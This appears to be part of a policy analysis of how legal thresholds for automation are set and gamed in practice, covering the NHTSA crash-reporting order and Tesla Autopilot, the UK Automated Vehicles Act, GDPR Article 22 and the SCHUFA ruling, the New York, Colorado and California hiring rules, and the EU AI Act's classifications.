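NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes since June 2021. Its order covers Level 2 systems as well as Levels 3 to 5, which NHTSA calls automated driving systems. A company has to report a crash within five days of learning about it if somebody died or went to hospital, if an airbag deployed, or if a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The rule applies only if the system was "engaged" at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. Under the 2025 version, an attempt to switch the system on during that period also counts, even if the system rejected it.

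Companies with systems at Levels 3 to 5 must also report a crash within five days if a vehicle needed towing, and file monthly reports on less serious crashes with property damage. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) says these extra duties apply because the systems perform the whole driving task without the driver's involvement.

The jump in obligations at Level 3 is therefore much smaller than in California, where reaching Level 3 triggers the whole permit scheme. A manufacturer can't avoid reporting a fatal crash by calling its system Level 2. NHTSA found that some companies had wrongly reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and others had done the reverse. Calling a Level 2 system automated only adds to a company's paperwork, so at least some of the errors look like confusion rather than attempts to avoid the rules.

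As of May 2026, NHTSA was keeping the order unchanged. It rejected a suggestion to drop Level 2 systems from it, saying that reports on those systems had informed many investigations. It also planned to make the order a permanent regulation. NHTSA's power over defects does not depend on the level of automation, because federal law treats both driver-assistance and self-driving systems as motor vehicle equipment, which manufacturers must recall if it is unsafe.

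### Autopilot switching off before impact

The 30-second rule matters for a June 2022 NHTSA finding about 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact (NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022)). People often cite this finding as evidence of bad faith, suspecting that Tesla programmed Autopilot to switch off so that the company could say it wasn't on when the car crashed.

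The finding doesn't establish that the company meant to hide Autopilot's involvement, because NHTSA's summary gives only an average and doesn't explain why Autopilot switched off. The figure would be the same if the system detected too late that it couldn't handle the situation, or if drivers grabbed the wheel at the last moment. In the eleven crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact, but some may have done so in the final two seconds. Forward collision warnings sounded in most of the 16 crashes, and automatic braking intervened in about half. A company that only wanted to hide its system's involvement would have needed neither, although both are separate safety features that could have worked whatever the company's motive.

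Switching the system off also would not have avoided the federal reports, because a system that was on one second before a crash counts as engaged. In addition, 12 of the 16 crashes happened before the reporting order existed. Someone at Tesla may still have thought that switching off would help in court or in the press. The timing can't show this, though design documents or internal messages could.

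The finding does show that the driver got no useful warning from the handover. This would be an obvious failure at Level 3, where the system is supposed to ask the human to take over, but it is consistent with the definition of Level 2, where the driver should already have been watching. NHTSA found that the emergency scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds in the crashes with video.

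Drivers often weren't watching the road, even when they followed the car's instructions. All eleven drivers had their hands on the wheel before impact. By the time NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and 13 of those crashes were fatal. Of 109 crashes with enough data, 59 involved a hazard that an attentive driver could have seen for at least five seconds before impact (NHTSA, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024).

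NHTSA concluded that drivers had crashed while meeting Tesla's own criteria for driver engagement. It called Tesla an outlier for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that would operate in many conditions, and it criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver isn't in control. The crash data show that a hand on the wheel is poor evidence of supervision, much like nominal human review of an automated decision. They can't show how often drivers were inattentive overall, since attentive drivers mostly avoided crashing. Tesla recalled the affected cars in December 2023, acknowledging that Autopilot's controls might not be sufficient for a system that needs constant supervision.

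### The UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024

The British Parliament has tried to make the threshold depend on more than the maker's description. Under section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle satisfies the self-driving test if its maker designed or adapted it with the intention that a feature would let it travel autonomously, and if it can do so "safely and legally". A vehicle travels autonomously when its equipment is in control and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. Officials apply the test for particular places and circumstances, so a car could pass for motorways but fail for city streets.

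The second condition is the main difference from the SAE levels. A company can give its system the role of driver, but the government has to agree that it drives well enough. The Act aims for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) points out that this is a higher standard than the average human driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted.

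Once a car is authorised and the feature is on, the person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge". Under the Act's *Part 2 Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), this is someone in a position to control the vehicle who isn't controlling it. With some exceptions, the user-in-charge does not commit an offence because of the way the vehicle drives, such as when it runs a red light. The immunity lasts only for a limited time after the car asks the user to take over, so users who sleep through the request can't rely on it.

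Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which takes over responsibility for the driving. According to SHMA's summary of the Act, this entity must also meet the other regulatory obligations and is named on a public register. If a vehicle can travel without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must also oversee it. In the United States, by contrast, it took a trial to establish Tesla's share of responsibility for the Benavides crash.

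The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also creates two marketing offences. One is marketing an unauthorised vehicle with words or symbols that ministers can reserve for authorised ones. The other is marketing an unauthorised vehicle in a way that is likely to make people think it can safely drive itself without monitoring. An advertisement like the one on Tesla's website in 2021 could be a crime under the second offence, whereas in California it exposed Tesla to a 30-day suspension.

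A manufacturer could still stay below the British threshold by claiming less than its car can do. The first condition depends on what the maker intends, and a company that expects drivers to keep watching does not intend the car to travel autonomously, however well it drives. The company would give up the immunity, which could be a strong selling point, and the marketing offences would limit how far it could hint that the car can do more. The maker of a good Level 2 system might readily accept these drawbacks to avoid becoming responsible for every journey.

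Nobody knows yet how makers will respond, because most of the scheme is not in force. The government published draft safety principles in June 2026 and took comments until September. It aims to have the secondary legislation in place by the second half of 2027, according to the UK Government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*. The draft principles do not cover how the car hands control back to the user, which is the part most specific to Level 3 but which the government is treating separately. A 2018 law let ministers list vehicles as automated, and Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) noted in June that the list was still empty.

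### Manufacturers retreat from Level 3

Carmakers have been moving back to Level 2. Mercedes-Benz was the first to sell a Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in the United States, in late 2023. It withdrew the system in January 2026, at least temporarily (Dnistran, *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*). BMW dropped its own Level 3 system from the updated 7 Series a few months later. Stellantis had shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026).

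Mercedes now offers what it calls "Level 2++", while BMW is concentrating on "Level 2+". Neither is an SAE level. The labels suggest a system that does nearly everything a Level 3 system does, but with the human still the driver.

This closely resembles the numerical model's prediction that firms will cluster below a threshold, but the companies gave commercial reasons. BMW cited limited customer benefit and a lack of demand for its €6,000 system, which worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h, in practice meaning traffic jams (heise's *Autonomous Driving*). electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) adds that the technology is expensive for something drivers can use in so few situations. Manufacturers may not want to say publicly that they fear liability, so their silence about it is weak evidence either way.

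The two explanations also work together. If Level 3 is worth little to customers, even a modest legal burden is enough to keep a company at Level 2. Mercedes expects the value to rise. According to WardsAuto, it is developing a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph, which would let drivers look away for most of a motorway journey.

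## Decisions made "solely" by machine: data protection and hiring rules

Privacy and hiring laws in Europe and the United States give people extra rights when a machine makes an important decision about them, such as whether they get a loan or a job interview. Usually a human also takes part, so legislators have to choose how much human involvement makes it a human decision. This choice matters to firms because paying someone to approve a system's decisions can be much cheaper than meeting the duties that come with automation.

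### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble's two examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention.

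Although the text refers to a right, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treated it in its SCHUFA judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. A firm may make solely automated decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. People can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

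Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends on the word "solely". If a bank's software rejects a loan application without human review, Article 22 applies. If the software recommends a rejection and a loan officer considers the application and agrees, Article 22 generally doesn't apply, though the rest of the GDPR does.

Article 22 doesn't specify how much the loan officer has to do. In 2018, the EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines that require more than a token gesture, and require it to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An officer who approves every automated decision wouldn't meet that test. But the applicant sees only a refusal and can't tell how long the officer spent on the application.

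### The SCHUFA judgment

Credit decisions in Germany were already split between two parties. SCHUFA, a private company, calculates scores that predict how likely people are to repay a loan, and banks use the scores to decide whom to lend to. This resembles a purchasing assistant divided to stay below a threshold, though the split was probably made for ordinary business reasons.

A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores in general, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which factors it had used or how much each one counted. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse declined to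 intervene. OQ appealed, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that a company that calculates a credit score is itself making an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on that score. The court considered three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must significantly affect the person. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's scoring was automated, and the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

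Under a narrower reading, OQ would have had a right to information but no way to get it. SCHUFA would not have had to explain its scoring to her, because it would not have made an automated decision. The bank might have had to explain, but banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates a score.

The court placed the decision at an earlier stage, before any human at the bank was involved, without changing what "solely" means. If loan officers almost always follow the score, the score counts as the decision. This handles nominal human review well, because nobody has to establish how carefully an officer read a file.

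The ruling also makes the threshold less certain. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, pointed out that the result rests on a factual finding about how often low scores lead to refusals. The court didn't have to decide what would happen if banks refused 70% of low scorers instead of nearly all. SCHUFA's legal position now depends partly on how its customers use its scores. It is also less clear how far the reasoning applies to a bank that calculates its own scores, since that bank could explain them itself.

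The judgment doesn't ban credit scoring, because national law can authorise it. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the existing German provision was good enough, since it regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

The European Commission has since proposed relaxing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, opposes the change and describes it as a move away from the general ban. The change may not survive the negotiations. EDRi, a digital rights network, noted in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft compromise between national governments appeared to have dropped it. Negotiators provisionally agreed the package's separate AI provisions on May 7, 2026, but by June the two parts had "diverged sharply", according to Truth on the Market's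 *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The amendment to Article 22 had not become law by then.

### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City has regulated employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for hiring or promotion. They must commission a yearly independent audit of how the tool's results differ by race and sex, post the findings online, and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

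The law covers software used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the city's rules limit this to cases where the tool's output is the only factor in the decision or the most important one, or where the employer uses it to override conclusions based on other factors.

Suppose two employers buy the same software for scoring résumés. The first gives the score 40% of the weight, and the interview and references 30% each. The second swaps the weights of the score and the interview. Only the first has to publish an audit, although the software scores every candidate identically for both. The first employer could escape the law by making the same swap. If its recruiters actually decide on an overall impression, it may only have to change the document that describes how they decide.

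The employer also decides whether the law applies to it. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examines how employers used this discretion. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

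The 95% of employers without a posted audit did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have used one in a way the law doesn't cover. Others may not have heard of the law or may still have been looking for an auditor. Some may have commissioned an audit but kept the results private, or posted them where the students couldn't find them. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can confirm compliance but not noncompliance.

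The 5% may be too high for employers of this kind because the researchers added employers from an earlier pilot study, which had searched for posted audits. But the students didn't apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers send only to applicants.

In a follow-up survey, 23 of the 26 employers that replied said the law did not apply to them, which may help explain the missing audits. Some may have been right, but the survey had no way to verify this. One company said it used these tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. That is lawful, but outsiders can't distinguish it from hiding an audit. Another employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't covered.

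The audits that did appear were suspiciously favourable. Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing one group's selection rate by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 can prompt further investigation. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below 0.8.

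Nearly all the tools may have been fair by this measure. But in a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so a low ratio doesn't violate it. Publishing one could still help federal regulators or rejected candidates sue, so an employer might well prefer to risk a city fine.

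The law seems to have changed some employers' behavior. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had avoided the tools altogether, even though the city had not yet taken any enforcement action. It is unclear whether this helped candidates. The human recruiters who replace the software may discriminate more or less than it did, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit them.

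### The State Comptroller's audit

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. This approach suits the problem poorly because a candidate rarely knows that an employer used a tool, let alone how much weight the employer gave it. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The audit found it "ineffective", citing problems with complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the department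 had found one.

The difference suggests that a determined investigator can learn much more than the city did. The violations are still only potential, because confirming one would require examining how the company made its hiring decisions. The department has promised improvements (DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

In the numerical model, a firm fakes compliance when faking is cheap and nobody audits the firm. New York employers didn't even need to fake it, because they could decide that the law didn't apply to them and do nothing. Wright and colleagues recommend removing most of this discretion by having the law cover any system that turns candidates' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it.

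### Colorado's 2026 law

Colorado has moved some way in that direction. Its first AI law, signed in May 2024, was due to take effect in February 2026. The legislature postponed it to June 30, a federal lawsuit challenged it, and the state's attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a pending challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)).

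The 2024 law applied when an AI system was a "substantial factor" in a decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires the system to "materially influence" the decision, which means its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking candidates or recommending one. Both employers in the résumé example would probably be covered, because a score with 30% of the weight is more than a trivial factor.

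Adding a reviewer therefore doesn't take a system outside the Colorado law if the system's output still affects the outcome. The firm has to tell people beforehand that it uses the system. If the decision goes against them, the firm has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's part in it. They can then ask for "meaningful human review", which the firm must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training, the authority to override the decision and enough information to understand the system's output. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence and "not default to the system output".

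A firm has little reason to add a nominal human reviewer to this system, because that wouldn't reduce its duties. It could still save money by conducting only a perfunctory review after someone complains, or by arguing that a proper review is not commercially reasonable.

A firm could exploit other gaps in the law. It excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for human review, but a résumé summary with no score can still ruin a candidate's chances by leaving out her best qualification. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and in most cases must first give firms 60 days to fix a violation. The attorney general may also issue rules and examples to clarify "materially influence", but the resources look limited. For the 2026–27 budget year, the legislature provided $46,190 and assumed that the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post.

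### California's definition of human involvement

The California Privacy Protection Agency first planned to cover technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions. The final rules, which its board adopted in July 2025, cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decisions, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". The agency explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* that it narrowed the test to focus on higher-risk uses and make the rules simpler for businesses, and that commenters had asked for a definition closer to those in other jurisdictions. Businesses must comply by January 1, 2027.

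This brings California close to Article 22, but California's rules themselves define the human's role. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* quotes the three requirements in that definition. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. A contractor who clicks "approve" on hundreds of cases an hour would fail the second requirement.

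California describes a reviewer much like Colorado's, but for the opposite legal purpose. Colorado entitles people to a proper review because its law covers the system, whereas a California business that provides one for every decision falls outside the rules, and candidates lose the right to opt out of the automated process or learn how it works. The National Law Review pointed out that businesses can avoid "burdensome compliance activities" by having enough human involvement. A business that does this is gaming the rules only if it doesn't actually carry out the careful review it claims to provide.

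Suppose software scores 500 job applicants and recommends 20 for interview. The table shows how the four laws would probably apply to three ways of using the software.

| Law | A recruiter opens only the top 20 | A recruiter clicks through all 500 and follows the scores | A trained recruiter gives the score the same weight as each of four other factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 GDPR | Applies | Applies, because the review is a token one | Probably doesn't apply |
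| Local Law 144 | Applies | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| California, from 2027 | Applies | Applies | Doesn't apply |

The last two columns differ in how the recruiter works, which outsiders can't see. Under every law except Colorado's, the employer benefits if a regulator mistakes the careless recruiter for the careful one. The EU AI Act also has rules on human involvement, which are separate from Article 22.

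### Whether reviewers correct machines

Laws that exempt decisions with a human reviewer assume that the reviewer will catch the machine's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded from the research available at the time that people were mostly unable to do what the policies expected of them. He also argued that the policies could do harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable, since a government could point to the human in charge.

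More recent experiments on hiring support him. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to screen candidates for 16 occupations. The researchers controlled résumé quality, and a simulated AI system recommended candidates. People who worked alone, or with a system that had no racial preference, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, people favoured the same group up to 90% of the time.

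In the same year, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a larger experiment, in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some got advice from a discriminatory system and others from one designed to be fair, and the two groups were equally likely to follow the advice. This makes it harder to attribute the result of the American experiment to its participants' inexperience.

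Both experiments, however, tested for bias, which is particularly hard to notice one case at a time. A recommendation to interview one qualified candidate over another looks reasonable on its own, and the pattern appears only across many decisions. A reviewer who misses this kind of bias might still notice that the software has confused two applicants or overlooked a degree.

Supporters of human review can also reply that it works when the reviewer has enough time, information and authority. Some evidence comes from a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding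 it required a supervisor's approval. The staff had other information about each case to check the score against. They didn't catch every error, but the finding is evidence against the idea that reviewers simply obey machines.

Colorado and California both require information and authority, but neither sets a minimum review time, the most expensive of the three. At four seconds each, a recruiter can click through 500 applications in about 33 minutes. At three minutes each, the job takes 25 hours, and the employer loses much of what it hoped to save with the software. Employers will be tempted to formally meet the definition while keeping reviews short.

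Regulators could ask for records of how long reviewers spend on each case, and could test the reviewers with deliberately wrong recommendations, as with the purchasing assistant's orders. Green similarly proposed that governments should need evidence that human oversight works before relying on it to justify an algorithm. If Article 22 or the California rules took this approach, a decision would count as automated until the firm showed that its reviewers could catch errors.

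## The EU AI Act: AI system, high-risk system and general-purpose model

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It covers software, even if nobody has yet used it to make a decision, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions made without real human involvement. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, which uses the system professionally.

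A provider's duties depend on three classifications. If its software is not an "AI system", the Act hardly applies. If the software is an AI system and is also "high-risk", the provider must meet requirements before selling it, including ones on data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. The developers of the large models inside such systems have separate duties, which are heavier if a model has "systemic risk". Autonomy appears in the rules for both AI systems and models, but it seldom determines how a product is classified.

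### What makes software an AI system

Article 3(1) defines an AI system in one sentence, which the *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide into seven elements. The guidelines are not binding, because only the CJEU can give a final interpretation of the Act.

| Element | How the Commission reads it | What fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on hardware and software, including quantum computers | Almost nothing |
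| Varying levels of autonomy | Has some independence from human involvement | Systems that people operate entirely by hand |
| May adapt after deployment | Can learn while in use, but need not | Nothing |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | Has goals that the developer wrote in, or that its behaviour reveals | Almost nothing |
| Infers how to generate outputs | Uses machine learning, or reasons from knowledge that experts encoded | Software that only follows human-written rules, and some simple statistical methods |
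| Outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Produces at least one of these | Very little |
| Can influence physical or virtual environments | Affects objects, data or other software | Very little |

The second element sets an autonomy threshold so low that nearly all software meets it. The Act's preamble explains it as "some degree of independence" from human involvement. A program that needs a person to type in every input still meets the threshold if it works out the output itself. At this stage, the level of autonomy does not change any duty.

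The Commission adds that autonomy and inference "go hand in hand", because a system's ability to infer makes it independent. If so, any software that infers is autonomous enough for the definition, and the definition excludes software almost entirely through its inference element.

The Act's definition of an AI system can produce odd results. Suppose somebody writes a short script that orders 60 dishwasher tablets from a particular shop whenever fewer than five are left. The script may do this unasked for years, but it isn't an AI system, because a person wrote every rule it follows. A chatbot that recommends a brand of tablets is an AI system, even though it can't buy anything.

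Inference covers more than machine learning. The Commission also counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which draw conclusions from rules and facts that doctors supplied. People wrote the rules for both these systems and the script, but an expert system seems to differ because it combines its rules to reach conclusions nobody wrote down. That difference could become hard to see if the script were long enough.

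### Regression and other simple methods

The Commission excludes four kinds of software: systems for improving mathematical optimisation, basic data processing, classical heuristics and simple prediction. It does so even though some of this software can infer "in a narrow manner". Some of the examples are easy to accept, such as an ordinary spreadsheet or a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's. The optimisation category is harder to accept because the Commission mentions linear and logistic regression in it.

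Lenders have used logistic regression for decades to estimate who will fail to repay. The method looks at past loans and finds the weights that best fit what happened to them. In a made-up example, it might produce this formula:

z = −2 + 0.8m − 0.5i

Here m is the number of payments the applicant missed last year and i is their income in tens of thousands of euros. The estimated probability of default is 1/(1 + e^−z). For someone who earns €30,000 and missed three payments, z is −1.1 and the probability is about 25%. If the same person had missed none, z would be −3.5 and the probability about 3%.

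The computer learned the weights 0.8 and 0.5 from examples labelled with the right answer, and no person chose them. The Commission calls this supervised learning and lists it first among the techniques that make inference possible. By that description, the lender's formula is an AI system.

The wording of the exclusion could cover anything that uses regression, or only software that speeds up or approximates regression and other established methods. The Commission suggests that many years of established use can indicate that a system does only "basic data processing", which favours the broad reading. But it also describes basic data processing as involving no "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage, and the lender's formula is a model learned from data. The narrow reading therefore fits the definition better, though a bank that uses regression has an incentive to prefer the broad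 one.

On the broad reading, a bank that scores loan applicants with a neural network would have a high-risk system, while a competitor that uses a regression and rejects almost the same people would be outside the Act. The first bank might then switch to a regression. This would reduce some of the risk, since anyone can inspect a regression's weights, but the regression could still discriminate because it also picks up any bias in the old loan records.

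Some of the exclusions are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines. The Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make software an AI system, then excludes a chess program that searches through possible moves and evaluates positions with a fixed formula. It also excludes machine-learning models that speed up weather simulations or predict traffic on a satellite network, although both learn from data. The high-risk category already spares harmless software, which may have been the Commission's aim, and the Commission itself expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. Excluding harmless software from the definition as well gains little, and it gives banks an argument they wouldn't otherwise have.

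### High-risk systems and intended purpose

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is if it is a product such as a medical device or lift, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an independent body to assess the product. The second is if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. Only the listed uses within these areas count, such as evaluating job candidates or scoring people's creditworthiness.

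In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission's summary page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, says the consultation ran until July 23, and in early September it still described the guidelines as a draft. The details could therefore change, and even the final version will not bind the courts.

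Under the draft, the "only relevant determinant" for the Annex III route is whether the system's intended purpose includes a listed use. Human involvement cannot change that purpose, so it "has no effect" on the classification. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and the European Commission treats that oversight as a duty that follows from high-risk status.

This is close to Colorado's approach. If software scores 500 job applicants, it is high-risk whether the recruiter opens only the top 20, clicks through all 500 or weighs the score against other evidence. Hiring a nominal reviewer, as an employer might do to escape the GDPR's Article 22, would not change that classification. One of the Commission's examples is a background-check tool that labels applicants as low, medium or high risk. A human formally reviews each file, but employers may drop the "high risk" applicants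 before anyone opens their files.

### Who decides what the purpose is

A system's intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider therefore has a lot of control over how the system is classified, as a carmaker does over a car's SAE level. For example, a provider could sell software that is good at ranking job applicants, call it a "general document assistant" and write terms of service that forbid using it for hiring.

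The European Commission tries to prevent this in the general part of the draft. If a provider presents its system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the intended purpose, particularly when they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use only in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it. A provider's advertising would therefore be evidence for how its system is classified, whereas in California, Tesla's advertising led to a case about misleading customers but did not bring its cars under the testing rules.

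If a provider clearly excludes hiring in all its materials but a customer uses the software for hiring anyway, the customer takes on the provider's duties because it has changed the intended purpose to a high-risk one. A July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), generally requires the original provider to help such a customer with documentation and technical access, unless the provider clearly specified that its system was not to become high-risk.

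Providers of general AI agents therefore have good reason to write clear exclusions. A small recruitment agency that ignores one could become a provider, perhaps without realising it, and take on all the duties of that role with no right to the documents it needs to carry them out.

### The four exemptions

A system whose use is listed in Annex III can still avoid high-risk status if it meets one of four conditions in Article 6(3). The examples in the table come from the draft guidelines.

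| Exempt task | Example of what qualifies | Example of what does not |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving the result of completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Finding inconsistencies in a teacher's marking | Replacing the teacher's marks without proper human review |
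| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

The exemptions share the idea that an exempt system does not materially influence the outcome. How autonomously the system works makes little difference. Software that sorts school applications can run unattended and stay exempt. But software that gives an official a single recommendation does not qualify for the exemption for preparatory work, even if she is free to ignore it.

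Human involvement matters slightly more here than elsewhere because it can help show that a system only prepares or refines what people do. For example, the European Commission would exempt software that transcribes and summarises an interview with a benefits applicant, as long as the case handler is present, can check the summary and doesn't treat it as decisive. But a provider can't get an exemption just by requiring human review.

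A system whose use is on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it would otherwise be exempt. Profiling, a term from the GDPR, means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. For example, software that checks a company's hiring decisions for inconsistencies would normally fit the third exemption, but it loses the exemption if it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who made the decisions. Most of the important hiring and credit tools probably cannot be exempted, since their main purpose is to evaluate people.

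### Self-assessment and splitting

Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. They must write down their reasoning before the system goes on the market, show it to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but still requires providers to register. Authorities can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

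The register is an improvement on New York's Local Law 144, under which an employer that decides the law doesn't apply to it need not do anything. Investigators in the EU will have a list of systems to check. But the register will include only systems whose providers admit that they have a listed use and then claim an exemption. A provider that maintains its software has nothing to do with hiring doesn't have to register it, and outsiders can't check that decision any more easily than they can in New York.

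Splitting a system into parts should be less useful as a way to gain an exemption. When several AI systems together materially influence a decision about a person, the draft treats them as one system, even if some would be exempt on their own. The Commission explicitly includes agentic systems that work through linked actions. A part is excluded from that combined system only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't feed into the decision.

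The draft also treats a credit agency's scoring system as high-risk if lenders will use the scores to decide on loans, even though the agency itself lends no money. In SCHUFA, the CJEU reached a similar result under the GDPR, but it relied on a finding that banks nearly always followed low scores. Under the AI Act, the intended use is enough, so nobody has to measure how closely banks follow the scores.

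### The postponed start

None of the high-risk requirements apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products. The amendment cites delays in setting up national authorities and writing the technical standards that companies would follow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026.

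The start date is also a threshold. If a provider has lawfully put even one unit of a system on the market before the cut-off, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A provider with a nearly finished hiring tool therefore has a reason to launch it before the cut-off and avoid significant changes afterwards. That would be difficult for AI agents, because their developers often replace the underlying model several times a year. A new model could well count as a significant change, but the draft guidelines don't settle this.

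### General-purpose models and the 10²⁵ threshold

A model is the trained network that makes predictions. A system is what people use, such as a chatbot or an AI agent, and usually consists of a model with an interface and some tools. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and which developers can build into many different systems. Providers of these models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

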